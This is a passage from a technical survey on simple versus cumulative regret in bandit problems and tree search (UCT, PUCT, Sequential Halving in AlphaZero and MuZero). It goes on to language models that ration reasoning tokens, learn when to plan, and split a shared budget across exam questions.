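The two aims are compatible up to a point. If an agent recommends each option with a probability equal to that option's share of the samples, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of samples, *n*. So a rule that keeps cumulative regret near ln *n* can reduce simple regret to about (ln *n*)/*n*. Conversely, Bubeck and colleagues turn any method that drives simple regret to zero into one whose cumulative regret per round also goes to zero. In stage *t*, the new method explores once and then plays the current recommendation *t* times, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the rounds.

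The conflict is over how fast simple regret can fall. Their main theorem concerns options that either win or lose. Suppose that for every such problem, an agent's expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times some function *e*(*n*). Take any set of three or more options whose win rates are all different and all below 1. Then there is a constant D, and an order in which to present the options, such that

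E[r<sub>n</sub>] ≥ (Δ/2) exp(−D *e*(*n*))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up. The theorem mentions the order because a naive agent that always picks the first option would have no regret if the best one happened to come first.

A smaller *e*(*n*) raises this floor. For UCB, *e*(*n*) is ln *n*, so the floor is a constant times *n*<sup>−D</sup> and simple regret can fall no faster than a power of *n*. Cumulative regret can never grow faster than *n*, and when *e*(*n*) = *n* the floor falls exponentially. Under uniform sampling, simple regret does fall exponentially.

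The proof depends on the chance that the best option looks bad through luck. If that option wins 70 per cent of the time, the chance that it loses all of its first *k* trials is 0.3<sup>k</sup>. Under uniform sampling, *k* grows in proportion to *n*, so this chance shrinks exponentially. An agent with low cumulative regret can't return to the option that often, because if the option really did always lose, each return would add to its regret. If it returns only *b* ln *n* times, the chance that every trial fails is 0.3<sup>b ln n</sup>, or about *n*<sup>−1.2b</sup>, which shrinks only as a power of *n*.

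To show how this bad luck can lead to a mistake, Bubeck and colleagues suppose that the worst option, like the best, has lost all its trials. Swapping the two options would then leave the evidence unchanged, so the agent cannot favour the right one in both arrangements.

They also prove upper limits on the simple regret of particular methods. The table below assumes ten options. The UCB agent uses α = 2 and recommends the option it has sampled most, while the uniform sampler recommends the option with the best average.

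| Situation | Limit for UCB | Limit for uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All gaps 0.2, 20,000 samples | 2.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−35</sup> |
| All gaps 0.2, 40,000 samples | 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−70</sup> |
| Any gaps, 20,000 samples | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The table gives guarantees, not measured regrets, and the true regrets may be much smaller. The guarantee for UCB requires at least 19,797 samples, which the first row only just meets. The main theorem also doesn't cover this example, because it requires different win rates and the gaps here are equal, so the table does not show that UCB must do worse here.

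Doubling the number of samples divides the limit for UCB by four and the limit for uniform sampling by about 10<sup>35</sup>. But it is hard to think of a decision where this would matter, because an expected loss of a few millionths is already negligible.

The last row is more relevant to an agent that doesn't know the gaps. With 2,000 samples per option, an average has a standard error of about 0.01, so an option that is worse by 0.02 or 0.03 can easily come out ahead. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee an expected simple regret below (1/20)√(K/*n*), or about 0.001 here, on every problem. In the worst case, simple regret falls roughly as 1/√*n* under both UCB and uniform sampling, though slightly more slowly under UCB.

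A designer can make UCB explore more by raising α, which raises the upper bound on its cumulative regret and lowers the upper bound on its simple regret. With gaps of 0.2 and 40,000 samples, raising α from 2 to 3 lowers the bound on simple regret from 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, while the bound on how often the agent samples each poor option rises by about 50%.

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, study a similar rule with an adjustable bonus. They prove that with a fixed number of samples, no algorithm can be optimal for both cumulative regret and the chance of finding the best option. They also show how the constants in Bubeck and colleagues' theorem depend on the gaps. For ten options with gaps of 0.2 and 20,000 samples, their own guarantee is too loose to be useful, because its approximate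 upper bound on the chance of picking the wrong option is more than 1.

### Why UCB can still find better moves

Bubeck and colleagues say that their theorem should be read as an asymptotic result only, although it holds for every *n*. They distinguish three regimes, whose boundaries depend on the problem:

- With many samples, uniform sampling is better.
- With a moderate number, UCB is better.
- With few samples, theory says little, and the best available guarantees are those that hold for any gaps, which are of similar size for both methods.

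They ran two simulations with 20 win-or-lose options and averaged each across 10,000 runs. In one, uniform sampling was competitive up to about 80 samples, or four per option. Beyond that, methods based on UCB had lower simple regret in both simulations. Uniform sampling never overtook them in the range tested. By the time it would, the regrets are usually too small to measure and may be below the computer's numerical precision.

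One would expect this when there are many options. With 400 samples for 20 options, uniform sampling gives each one 20, including options that were obviously bad after ten. UCB soon concentrates on the few that could still be best, which are the ones the agent has to tell apart. Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, start from the similar observation that badly calibrated versions of UCB keep regret low and still identify the best option quickly, and their analysis helps to explain why.

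So the theorem is a poor reason to replace UCB with uniform sampling in a program that has seconds to choose a move. It does suggest a different change. Tolpin and Shimony argue that UCB is right to concentrate on promising options but samples the current favourite too often. Once the favourite has a reliable average, another sample of it seldom changes the decision. They tested two alternatives:

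- **Half-greedy sampling** gives the current favourite half of the samples and divides the rest at random among the other options. Its simple regret falls exponentially. With 32 options, their limits imply that it needs about a third fewer samples than uniform sampling for the same guarantee.
- **UCB with a larger bonus** replaces ln *n* in the formula with √*n*. The agent then returns to poor options about √*n* times, so its cumulative regret also grows as √*n*. Its simple regret falls roughly as exp(−*c*√*n*/2), where *c* plays the role of α. This is slower than exponential but faster than any power of *n*, and it has the same form as the floor in Bubeck and colleagues' theorem.

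On randomly generated problems with 32 options, averaged over 10,000 experiments, both alternatives had lower simple regret than standard UCB at every number of samples tested. The larger bonus improved relative to half-greedy sampling as the number of samples grew. These results are better evidence for minimising simple regret than the theorem, because the advantage appears at practical budgets. However, these problems involve a single choice, whereas samples inside a search tree are also used to estimate how good a position is, and minimising cumulative regret may be reasonable for that purpose.

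### How fast simple regret can fall

*Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) shows that Sequential Halving, which repeatedly drops the worse half of the options, comes within logarithmic factors of the √(K/*n*) lower bound. A variant removes those factors.

They also show that an agent needs far fewer samples when many options are good. Suppose it only needs an option within ε of the best, and *m* of the K options easily meet that standard while the rest clearly fall short. The number of samples it needs is then proportional to K/(*m*ε<sup>2</sup>). With 1,000 options of which 100 are good, the task is about as hard as finding one good option among ten. Simple regret reflects this because it is small whenever the chosen option is nearly as good as the best. The chance of missing the single best option depends instead on the gap between the best and second-best options,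 and Zhao and colleagues note that this measure is usually uninformative until the sample is very large.

Their other algorithm works even with fewer samples than options. It runs Sequential Halving on small random subsets of the options and gradually enlarges the subsets. If a Go program had 200 legal moves and time for 100 simulations, the version of UCB described above would use all 100 simulations to try half of the moves once.

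When the options form a continuum, like the positions of a dial, there is no fixed gap between the best option and the next. *Instance-Dependent Bandit Convex Optimization in One Dimension* (2026) considers problems in which the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the setting. In some hard cases, every method's simple regret is at least about 1/√*n*. The paper proves that an agent that must guarantee its answer at a set level of confidence cannot beat this rate in easier cases either.

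For cumulative regret, the best possible rate is known for every problem, and some algorithms achieve it on all of them. No such algorithm exists for finding the best option with a fixed number of samples. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) compares adaptive algorithms with a fixed plan made by someone who already knows the true averages. The plan cannot react to results, but it gives each option the ideal share of the samples for that problem. Goldberger proves that with three or more options, no single algorithm can reduce its chance of error as fast as the plan does on every problem. With ten options and normally distributed results, every algorithm has some problem on which it eventually needs about 1.8 times as many samples as the plan to reach the same chance of error.

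An agent has to spread its samples before it knows which comparison will be hard. It may need to separate two close contenders, or to check whether an option that looks hopeless is really the best. Samples used for one task don't help with the other.

Designers therefore usually settle for a rule that does well in the worst case, after adjusting for how hard each problem is. Many such rules, including Sequential Halving, require the number of samples in advance to schedule their eliminations, so they do not suit a search that may be stopped at any time. One remedy is to restart the procedure with twice as many samples whenever it finishes, but this discards earlier results.

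Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2025), in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, avoid both problems. Their algorithm uses the averages so far to calculate what share of the samples each option should have received, then divides the next batch among the options that have fallen short. It keeps all its data and never requires the budget as an input. They prove that its worst-case rate is still within a constant factor of the best possible. In their tests on synthetic and real data, it also beat Sequential Halving and other rules that were given the budget.

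### What neither regret includes

Neither cumulative regret nor simple regret accounts for the computation spent on deliberation. Cumulative regret grows when the agent samples bad options, but not when it samples the best option, however long it continues. Simple regret includes no penalty for sampling, so an agent that cared only about simple regret would never have a reason to stop.

The value of computation (VOC) includes this cost. In Hay and colleagues' model, where each of the N computations has a price *c*, the net value of a policy, averaged over the agent's initial beliefs, is

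V = E[μ\*] − (E[r<sub>N</sub>] + *c* E[N])

The agent cannot change E[μ\*], the average value of the best option, so the best policy minimizes expected simple regret plus the expected penalty for computation. In the earlier example with a known option worth 0.5, running all 22 simulations gives a simple regret of 0.005, against 0.020 for the optimal policy. Adding a penalty of 0.01 per simulation raises these figures to 0.225 and 0.048.

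The formula also implies that an agent should stop searching when further simulations are worth less than the computation they use. Statisticians often use a different rule, under which the agent stops once it is, say, 95 per cent sure that it has found the best option. Goldberger notes that, in the long run, one algorithm does this with as few samples as possible on every problem. But if two moves win 70.0 and 69.9 per cent of their games, an agent with this rule would need an enormous number of simulations to tell them apart, and it would gain at most a thousandth of a win. Under the first rule, it would pick either move and stop.

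Qin and Russo's *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) combines cumulative regret, simple regret and a penalty for continuing in one model. An experimenter tries options on members of a large population and can stop at any point and give everyone else the option that looks best. The designer can define the penalty for each trial. If the penalty is the regret of the option tried, the theory reproduces Lai and Robbins's result for cumulative regret. If the penalty is the same for every trial, as in most searches, the theory reproduces the known optimum for finding the best option at a set level of confidence.

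As the population grows very large, the best policies for these two cases differ only in the share of trials they give to the leading option. They divide the remaining trials in the same way, so that evidence builds up equally fast against each inferior option. This supports Tolpin and Shimony's diagnosis that UCB's main fault as a search rule is sampling the leading option too much.

Qin and Russo illustrate this with six options and a population of 100 million. Their rule tries the current leader with a fixed probability and otherwise tries a plausible challenger. Moving some trials from the leader to challengers made the experiment far shorter and hardly changed the total regret, because the experimenter identified the best option sooner and could then give it to everyone else.

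The theory assumes that finding the best option is worth far more than the trials needed to find it. Qin and Russo say it does not apply when the population is small, when trials are comparatively expensive or when the options are nearly indistinguishable. In those cases, it may be better to settle quickly for an option that is not the best. A program with a few seconds to choose between similar moves is in much the same position and must weigh each further simulation against the time it takes.

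## Does tree search improve when it is built around simple regret?

Tree search has to use its samples both to pick a move and to estimate how good the later positions are. UCT uses UCB for both.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, uses a rule called PUCT instead. Its neural network takes in a position and produces an estimate of the result, which replaces the rollout, and a probability P(*a*) for each move, called the prior. In simplified form, the score of move *a* in position *s* is

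Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* P(*a*) √N(*s*) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*))

Q(*s*, *a*) is the average result of the simulations that made this move, N(*s*, *a*) is the number of those simulations, and N(*s*) is the number of simulations that reached the position. The designer chooses the exploration constant *c*, as in UCB.

Suppose *c* is 1, and the network gives move A a prior of 0.6 and move B a prior of 0.02. AlphaZero counts the average of an untried move as zero. If A keeps averaging 0.55, the program will not try B until it has run more than 800 simulations, whereas UCB tries it at the start. PUCT therefore saves many simulations when the network is right, but is slow to correct the network's mistakes.

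*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) traces PUCT to a bandit rule for keeping cumulative regret low when the agent starts with a prediction. AlphaZero, which uses PUCT, therefore has the same mismatch that Hay and colleagues found in UCT.

### A separate rule at the root

Tolpin and Shimony change only the first step of each simulation. At the root, where the program has to pick a move, they use a rule suited to simple regret, either half-greedy sampling or UCB with the larger bonus. From the second step on, they use ordinary UCB.

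The program needs a different rule below the root because it is estimating how much each position there is worth. Suppose a move leads to a position with two continuations, one worth 0.9 and the other 0.1. The position is worth 0.9, since a sensible player would take the better continuation. But UCT values a position by averaging all the simulations that pass through it, so dividing them equally between the two continuations would give 0.5. UCB sends most of them to the better continuation, which brings the average close to 0.9. On average, the estimate falls short of the true value by exactly the cumulative regret divided by the number of simulations, so the program needs low cumulative regret here.

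Tolpin and Shimony built random two-level trees around this trap. They paired opposite continuations so that uniform sampling would always rate each pair at 0.5. With 16 or 64 moves at the root, one of the two-stage searches had the lowest simple regret. The version with the larger bonus beat UCT except when there were few samples, and both versions' advantage grew with the number of moves.

They also used the sailing problem, a standard test in which a boat has to cross a lake as quickly as possible while the wind keeps changing. They ran every method with a range of exploration constants. On a lake of 6×6 squares, UCT did worse than both two-stage searches, and its results depended much more on the constant. The larger bonus beat UCT at every setting, and half-greedy sampling beat it at all but a small range of settings. The differences grew on larger lakes.

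Tolpin and Shimony had expected UCT to be sensitive in this way because it uses one constant for both the root, which needs more exploration, and the positions below it, which need less. They suggest that even raising the constant at the root alone would improve UCT.

### Estimating what each simulation is worth

Tolpin and Shimony also tried a root rule that is closer to the value of computation. If α is the leading move, β is the runner-up, and move *i* has averaged X<sub>i</sub> over *n*<sub>i</sub> samples, the estimated values of another sample are

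- for the leader: X<sub>β</sub> / (*n*<sub>α</sub> + 1) × exp(−2(X<sub>α</sub> − X<sub>β</sub>)<sup>2</sup> *n*<sub>α</sub>)
- for any other move: (1 − X<sub>α</sub>) / (*n*<sub>i</sub> + 1) × exp(−2(X<sub>α</sub> − X<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> *n*<sub>i</sub>)

The numerator bounds the possible gain. If the leader proved worthless, the program could switch to the runner-up, and no other move can beat the leader by more than 1 − X<sub>α</sub>. The denominator reflects that each new sample shifts an average less than the one before. The exponential bounds the probability that the two moves are in the wrong order.

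For the three Go moves that had won 35, 34 and 10 of their fifty games, the formulas give rough upper limits of 0.0128, 0.0057 and about 10<sup>−13</sup>. The program would sample the leader next, later sample the runner-up, and in practice never sample the third move. These limits never reach zero, as the myopic policy's exact values can, so the program can always rank its next simulations. On random trees with 32 moves at the root, this rule had lower regret than UCT and both two-stage searches.

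Hay and colleagues tested refined versions on 25 win-or-lose options with random win rates. UCB had considerably higher regret at every budget tested, starting at 200 samples, with 10,000 runs per budget. In another test with 25 options, each sample carried a penalty and the agent decided when to stop. The blinkered policy did best across a wide range of penalties. UCB did worse even with a good stopping rule, so the way it chose samples also hurt its performance.

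They then added the rule to Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it against Pachi's own UCT engine on the 9×9 board. Their player used the value estimates at the root and UCT below. It stopped searching when no simulation at the root had an estimated value above one millionth, and it saved the unused simulations for the next move. With a nominal budget of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of 1,000 games, a lead of about 100 Elo points. The method helped less with smaller budgets, where stopping early led to poor moves, and with larger ones, where saved simulations added little to later decisions.

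This result cannot be attributed to the root rule alone, because the two players differed in when they stopped as well as in what they simulated. Both could save unused simulations, but the opponent kept Pachi's original stopping rule. Hay and colleagues also chose the threshold by trying a range of values against this same opponent. They avoided Pachi's stronger engines because the extra features would have obscured the comparison.

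### Exploring at every depth

The argument for using UCB below the root depends on the program estimating a position's value by averaging simulation results. A program that calculates the value differently can explore more freely throughout the tree.

Zohar Feldman and Carmel Domshlak's algorithm BRUE splits each simulation into two parts. It picks moves uniformly at random down to a certain depth, which varies from one simulation to the next. After that, it follows the moves that currently look best and uses the result to update only the estimate at the point where it switched. The random moves therefore don't pull down the estimates of the positions they pass through. Feldman and Domshlak prove that simple regret falls exponentially with the number of simulations.

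In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) use a chain of ten decisions to show how badly UCT can fail. The agent can leave at the first step with a reward of 0.9, and the reward for leaving drops by 0.1 at each later step. If it continues all ten times, it gets 1. UCT soon favors leaving at the first step, and the number of simulations it needs to find the better path grows like a tower of ten nested exponentials. An agent that chose at random would reach the end about once in a thousand simulations.

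Painter and colleagues' alternative, Boltzmann Tree Search, usually picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so a higher α makes the choice more even. It also picks a small share of moves uniformly at random. It values a position by the estimate for its best move, so exploring a bad continuation does not lower the value. They prove that the algorithm's simple regret falls exponentially for every α.

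An older method, MENTS, also explores the chain well, but its objective also rewards randomness. If the final reward is 0.5 instead of 1, the best plan is to leave immediately for a reward of 0.9. With α = 1, MENTS still ranks continuing higher, because the bonus for random choices raises the value of continuing to 2.74.

Painter and colleagues report consistently good results for their methods on grid mazes and Go. But the exponential guarantees, like Bubeck and colleagues' theorem, do not specify the constants. In a game with 200 possible moves at each turn, random exploration would almost never follow a particular line of play for more than a few moves.

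### Sequential Halving in AlphaZero

Danihelka and colleagues rebuilt AlphaZero's search with Sequential Halving at the root. They reasoned, much as Tolpin and Shimony did, that only the final choice of move matters at the root, because there is no position above it that depends on its average value.

Suppose the program has 200 simulations and 16 candidate moves. Reducing 16 candidates to one takes four rounds, so each round gets about 50 simulations. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to chemical process design, uses this schedule:

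| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each | Running total for each survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 | 49 |

If the program divided the simulations equally, each candidate would get 12 or 13. The two finalists get about four times as many, which would halve the standard error of their averages if the results were independent. In the last round, the favourite gets no more simulations than the other finalist, so the schedule avoids oversampling the favourite, as UCB tends to do. The schedule also has no exploration constant, and in preliminary experiments Danihelka and colleagues found it easier to tune than two rules based on UCB.

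The program still has to choose the 16 candidates from as many as 362 possible actions on a full-size Go board. Taking the moves with the highest priors can make it play worse than it would without searching. Suppose three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, their priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program can simulate only two. It would average 0.2 by drawing a move at random according to the priors, but it would always get 0 by simulating the two moves with the highest priors and playing the better one.

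Danihelka and colleagues instead add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior and keep the moves with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing moves in proportion to their priors, without drawing any move twice. In the example, the good move is among the two candidates about 49 per cent of the time.

The program then ranks the candidates by the same sums plus a term that increases with their estimated values. Without that term, the top candidate would be a random draw from the network's priors. Adding it can only change the choice to a move with a higher estimated value. So if the estimates are correct, the search is on average at least as good as the network alone, which AlphaZero's search does not guarantee.

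They tested the method mainly on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns a model of the game's rules. They trained the original and Gumbel versions on 9×9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move, then gave every trained version 800 per move in test games. The original failed to learn with 16 simulations or fewer, while the Gumbel version learned even with two. With 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions did at least as well as the originals in chess and on the full Go board, but they no longer had a large advantage.

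Sequential Halving doesn't explain the gains at the smallest budgets. According to *MiniZero* (2023), the halving begins only when simulations outnumber candidates. In the 9×9 experiments with up to 16 simulations, there were as many candidates as simulations, so each candidate got just one. The Gumbel version also learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with two simulations and no halving, which Danihelka and colleagues credit to the Gumbel sampling.

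The Gumbel version also changes how the network is trained. AlphaZero trains its network to imitate how often the search visited each move, but with only two visits, those counts are a poor guide to which move is best. The Gumbel version trains its network on the moves' estimated values instead. These experiments are therefore strong evidence for the combined changes but weak evidence for the simple-regret rule at the root.

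### A test with a language model

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same change to a language model. Its method, ReSCALE, replaces the PUCT and random noise that an AlphaZero-style search uses at the root with Gumbel sampling and Sequential Halving. Each move is one line of reasoning, and a trained value network scores the unfinished answers.

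The base model was Llama 2 7B, which they first trained on each task. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. They tested several tree sizes and numbers of simulations, and grouped these settings by the number of tokens used. The large budget was 16,000 to 18,000 tokens for GSM8K and 4,000 to 6,000 for Game24. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent across the settings in each group.

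| Task | Search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | AlphaZero-style | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K | ReSCALE | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Game24 | AlphaZero-style | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Game24 | ReSCALE | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

ReSCALE was slightly worse than the AlphaZero-style search at the small budget, but it continued to improve with a larger budget, while the AlphaZero-style search got worse. At the large budget on GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search did only slightly better than sampling 32 complete answers and taking the one with the highest score. That sampling method reached 53.4 per cent with only 3,500 tokens.

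Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees that produced the wrong answers. The AlphaZero-style search had put most of its simulations into a few lines and few into the rest, and larger budgets made the imbalance worse. A rule that too often samples the option it currently rates highest would be expected to cause this problem.

They also removed each component in turn, using GSM8K with 50 simulations per search. The full method scored 60.1 per cent. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points when they replaced Sequential Halving with PUCT, and by 1.7 points when they removed the Gumbel noise. Sequential Halving contributed most of the gain, unlike in the small Go experiments. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models solve nearly all GSM8K problems without tree search, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to them.

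### Objective, budget or tuning?

The comparison with PUCT is good evidence that the rule used at the root matters, because the language model and value network stayed the same. It doesn't prove that the simple-regret objective caused the difference, because Sequential Halving is also designed for a known budget, keeps several candidates in the early rounds and has no exploration constant that could be poorly tuned.

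Tuning explains part of the advantage. On Game24, an AlphaZero-style search at the small budget achieved the highest score of any setting, 86.7 per cent, while ReSCALE never exceeded 85.9. On GSM8K, the best settings reached 58.8 per cent for the AlphaZero-style search and 60.2 for ReSCALE. Designers may therefore lose little by keeping PUCT if they can tune it on similar problems, but they have more reason to switch if they can't. Tuning can't explain the whole advantage, because the larger bonus beat UCT at every setting in the sailing problem.

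A search that keeps PUCT can also improve by using a fixed budget better. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) multiply PUCT's exploration bonus by the fraction of the token budget that remains. As the budget runs down, their search also raises the scores of deeper unfinished answers and becomes less likely to open new branches.

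They tested the method on three language models with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens per problem. Averaged over the budgets, the method beat ordinary tree search for every model, both on the hardest problems in MATH500 and on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. With Qwen3-32B, the largest model, accuracy rose from 75.8 to 79.8 per cent on the MATH500 problems and from 27.8 to 31.1 per cent on the AIME.

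The search spends its last tokens on the current favourites because a promising line of reasoning may not have an answer yet, and the program can't use it until the model finishes it. Tolpin and Shimony's advice doesn't apply here, since it assumes that another sample of the favourite would only refine an estimate.

The ordinary PUCT search in Miyamoto and colleagues' experiments also never lost accuracy as the budget grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, so the decline that Ugadiarov and colleagues found is not inevitable with PUCT. The results may differ because Miyamoto and colleagues' search returns the best finished answer anywhere in the tree, while Ugadiarov and colleagues' commits to one line of reasoning at a time and cannot undo an early mistake.

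Another possibility is that Sequential Halving helps mainly by spreading the simulations out. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) runs many simulations at once on parallel hardware. If several of them reach the same position, the neural network gives the same evaluation each time, so the duplicates add nothing. On 9×9 Go, using Sequential Halving at the root clearly improved a simple version of the program. It had no further effect on the full version, which already varies its simulations more and corrects for duplicates. Other methods can evidently provide the same benefit, at least in a parallel search.

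Tree search can also be improved without changing the root objective. Gumbel AlphaZero gives all its value estimates in a position the same weight, based on the most-visited move. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the weight separately for each move, so that an estimate from three visits counts for less than one from forty. Over five training runs on 9×9 Go, this raised the average rating by 108 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 65 per cent of games. That is roughly the advantage Hay and colleagues' player had over UCT.

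Apart from Hay and colleagues' player, the searches described so far do not weigh the benefit of another simulation against the computation it uses. For comparison, Miyamoto and colleagues included LiteSearch, which can stop early. It used fewer tokens, but with Llama 3.1 8B it averaged at most 28.1 per cent on the hard MATH500 problems, against 39.0 for ordinary tree search. Their test gave no credit for unused tokens, so stopping early could do little to improve the results. Whether the tokens saved would justify the lower accuracy depends on what a token costs and what a correct answer is worth.

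## Can language models learn to think only when it pays?

A language model working through a list of questions faces much the same problem as Dean and Boddy's robot at its conveyor belt, because the tokens it uses on one question are not available for the others. When thinking has diminishing returns, the model should likewise give each token to the question that gains most from it, and stop when the largest gain is no more than the price of the token.

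Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for two questions worth one point each. Each further 1,000 tokens raises its chance of a correct answer as follows:

| Tokens | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Second 1,000 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Third 1,000 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Fourth 1,000 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Fifth 1,000 | +0.01 | +0.06 |

An even split gives an expected score of 0.85 + 0.75 = 1.60. Moving 1,000 tokens from the easy question to the hard one loses 0.05 and gains 0.12, which raises the score to 1.67. Moving another 1,000 would lose 0.20 and gain only 0.06. If the easy question carried three points, its third 1,000 tokens would be worth 0.15 and the even split would be best. If instead every 1,000 tokens used deducted 0.15 points, the model should use 2,000 on the easy question and 3,000 on the hard one, and leave the rest unused.

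In general, let p<sub>i</sub>(*t*) be the chance of answering question *i* correctly after *t* tokens, v<sub>i</sub> its points and λ the price of a token. Every question the model works on should then satisfy

v<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>′(t<sub>i</sub>) = λ

A question gets no thinking tokens if the first one would add less than λ. When the total budget is fixed, λ is set so that the tokens spent across all questions add up to that budget.

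The rule fails when returns don't diminish, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's newspaper example. If a proof takes 3,000 tokens and half a proof scores no points, the model has to compare whole attempts by points per token. Whether or not returns diminish, the model needs a rough estimate of how much extra thinking would help before doing it.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, brought the value of computation (VOC) into the training of language models. They reward a chain of reasoning by

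R = log p(answer | question, reasoning) − log p(answer | question) − γ log(number of tokens)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The last term penalizes length, with γ set to 0.1. Because the penalty is logarithmic, each doubling of the length subtracts about 0.07, and the thousandth token adds a tenth as much to the penalty as the hundredth. A fixed penalty per token also worked adequately, but the logarithmic one worked better for chains of very different lengths.

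Suppose the model would answer correctly 30 per cent of the time without reasoning. A chain of 100 tokens that raises this to 90 per cent scores 1.10 − 0.46 = 0.64. A chain of 200 tokens that raises it to 92 per cent scores 1.12 − 0.53 = 0.59, so the shorter chain is better.

De Sabbata and colleagues use this reward in Expert Iteration, a method in which a model learns from the best of its own attempts. The model writes four chains for each training question. The program discards those that lead to a wrong answer and keeps the remaining chain with the highest reward. It then fine-tunes the original model on the kept chains, and the resulting model writes the chains for the next round. If all four chains fail, the program gives the model the correct answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there.

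The program only compares chains for the same question, so the second term of the reward is the same for all of them and doesn't affect which one is selected. The method therefore selects short chains that make the correct answer likely, whether or not the question needed any reasoning.

The table gives averages over four sets of questions on science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. STaR, an older method, also uses Expert Iteration but selects only for correctness.

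| Model | Method | Accuracy (per cent) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Prompted reasoning | 56.6 | 194 |
| Phi-2 | STaR | 63.2 | 157 |
| Phi-2 | Rational Metareasoning | 64.7 | 123 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompted reasoning | 63.7 | 148 |
| Llama-3-8B | STaR | 63.9 | 120 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rational Metareasoning | 64.4 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompted reasoning | 57.5 | 183 |
| Mistral-7B | STaR | 60.1 | 157 |
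| Mistral-7B | Rational Metareasoning | 60.5 | 114 |

The models generated 20 to 27 per cent fewer tokens than under STaR, and the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error. Most of the saving came on easy questions, which De Sabbata and colleagues defined as those Phi-2 could answer without reasoning. Mistral's reasoning chains averaged 32 tokens on easy questions, against 98 under STaR, and 125 on hard ones, against 149. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects that was not part of the training, the models used 29 to 55 per cent fewer tokens than under STaR, and accuracy changed by less than two points.

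However, calculating the reward requires the correct answer, which is available only in training, so the trained model does not calculate the VOC as it runs. It has learned to write little when a question resembles those on which short chains did well, which may fail on a question that only looks easy. The penalty for length is also fixed in training, so an operator who later cares more about accuracy can't simply lower it.

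### When an agent should plan

An agent that acts over many steps has to decide repeatedly whether to think again. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied this in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-like game, and in a maze-like search problem. In their framework, the agent should write a new plan when the expected improvement over the old one outweighs the tokens and time it takes and the instability it causes. Hay and colleagues' model doesn't include instability, which matters because an agent that keeps replacing one mediocre plan with another can wander back and forth without finishing anything.

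In both environments, Llama-3.3-70B did best when it planned every few steps, and worse when it planned at every step or never. In the search problem, planning at every step led to the most backtracking. Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because it often ended up always planning or never planning.

Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 games in which the larger one had planned at varying intervals. They then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for each token of a plan. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent that could plan did worse than one that couldn't. After both stages, it beat an agent trained the same way without plans. Higher penalties led to fewer written plans with little loss of performance, but fewer plans also leave a supervisor less to read.

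The trained 8B agent slightly outscored the untrained 70B model, 0.387 to 0.379, with 85 per cent fewer tokens. This comparison can't separate the effect of learning when to plan from the effect of practising the game. A trained agent that planned on a fixed schedule would have been a better control, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of plans the agent completed from 16 to 20 per cent, and the share it appropriately abandoned from 35 to 41 per cent. This evidence is more direct, but the changes are modest and a language model judged whether plans were completed or appropriately abandoned.

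### One budget for several questions

Models that learn to reason well do not automatically learn to ration their reasoning. Fan and colleagues gave seven models exams with a single token budget for all the questions, and measured how the effort spent on each question correlated with its position, points and difficulty. In exams of twenty questions, the correlation with position was −0.48, so later questions got less effort. The correlation with points was only 0.11. Harder questions did get more effort, but this correlation fell from 0.33 in exams of five questions to 0.11 in exams of twenty, where rationing mattered most. The models seem to have kept working on hard questions once they had started them, without deciding beforehand that those questions deserved the tokens.

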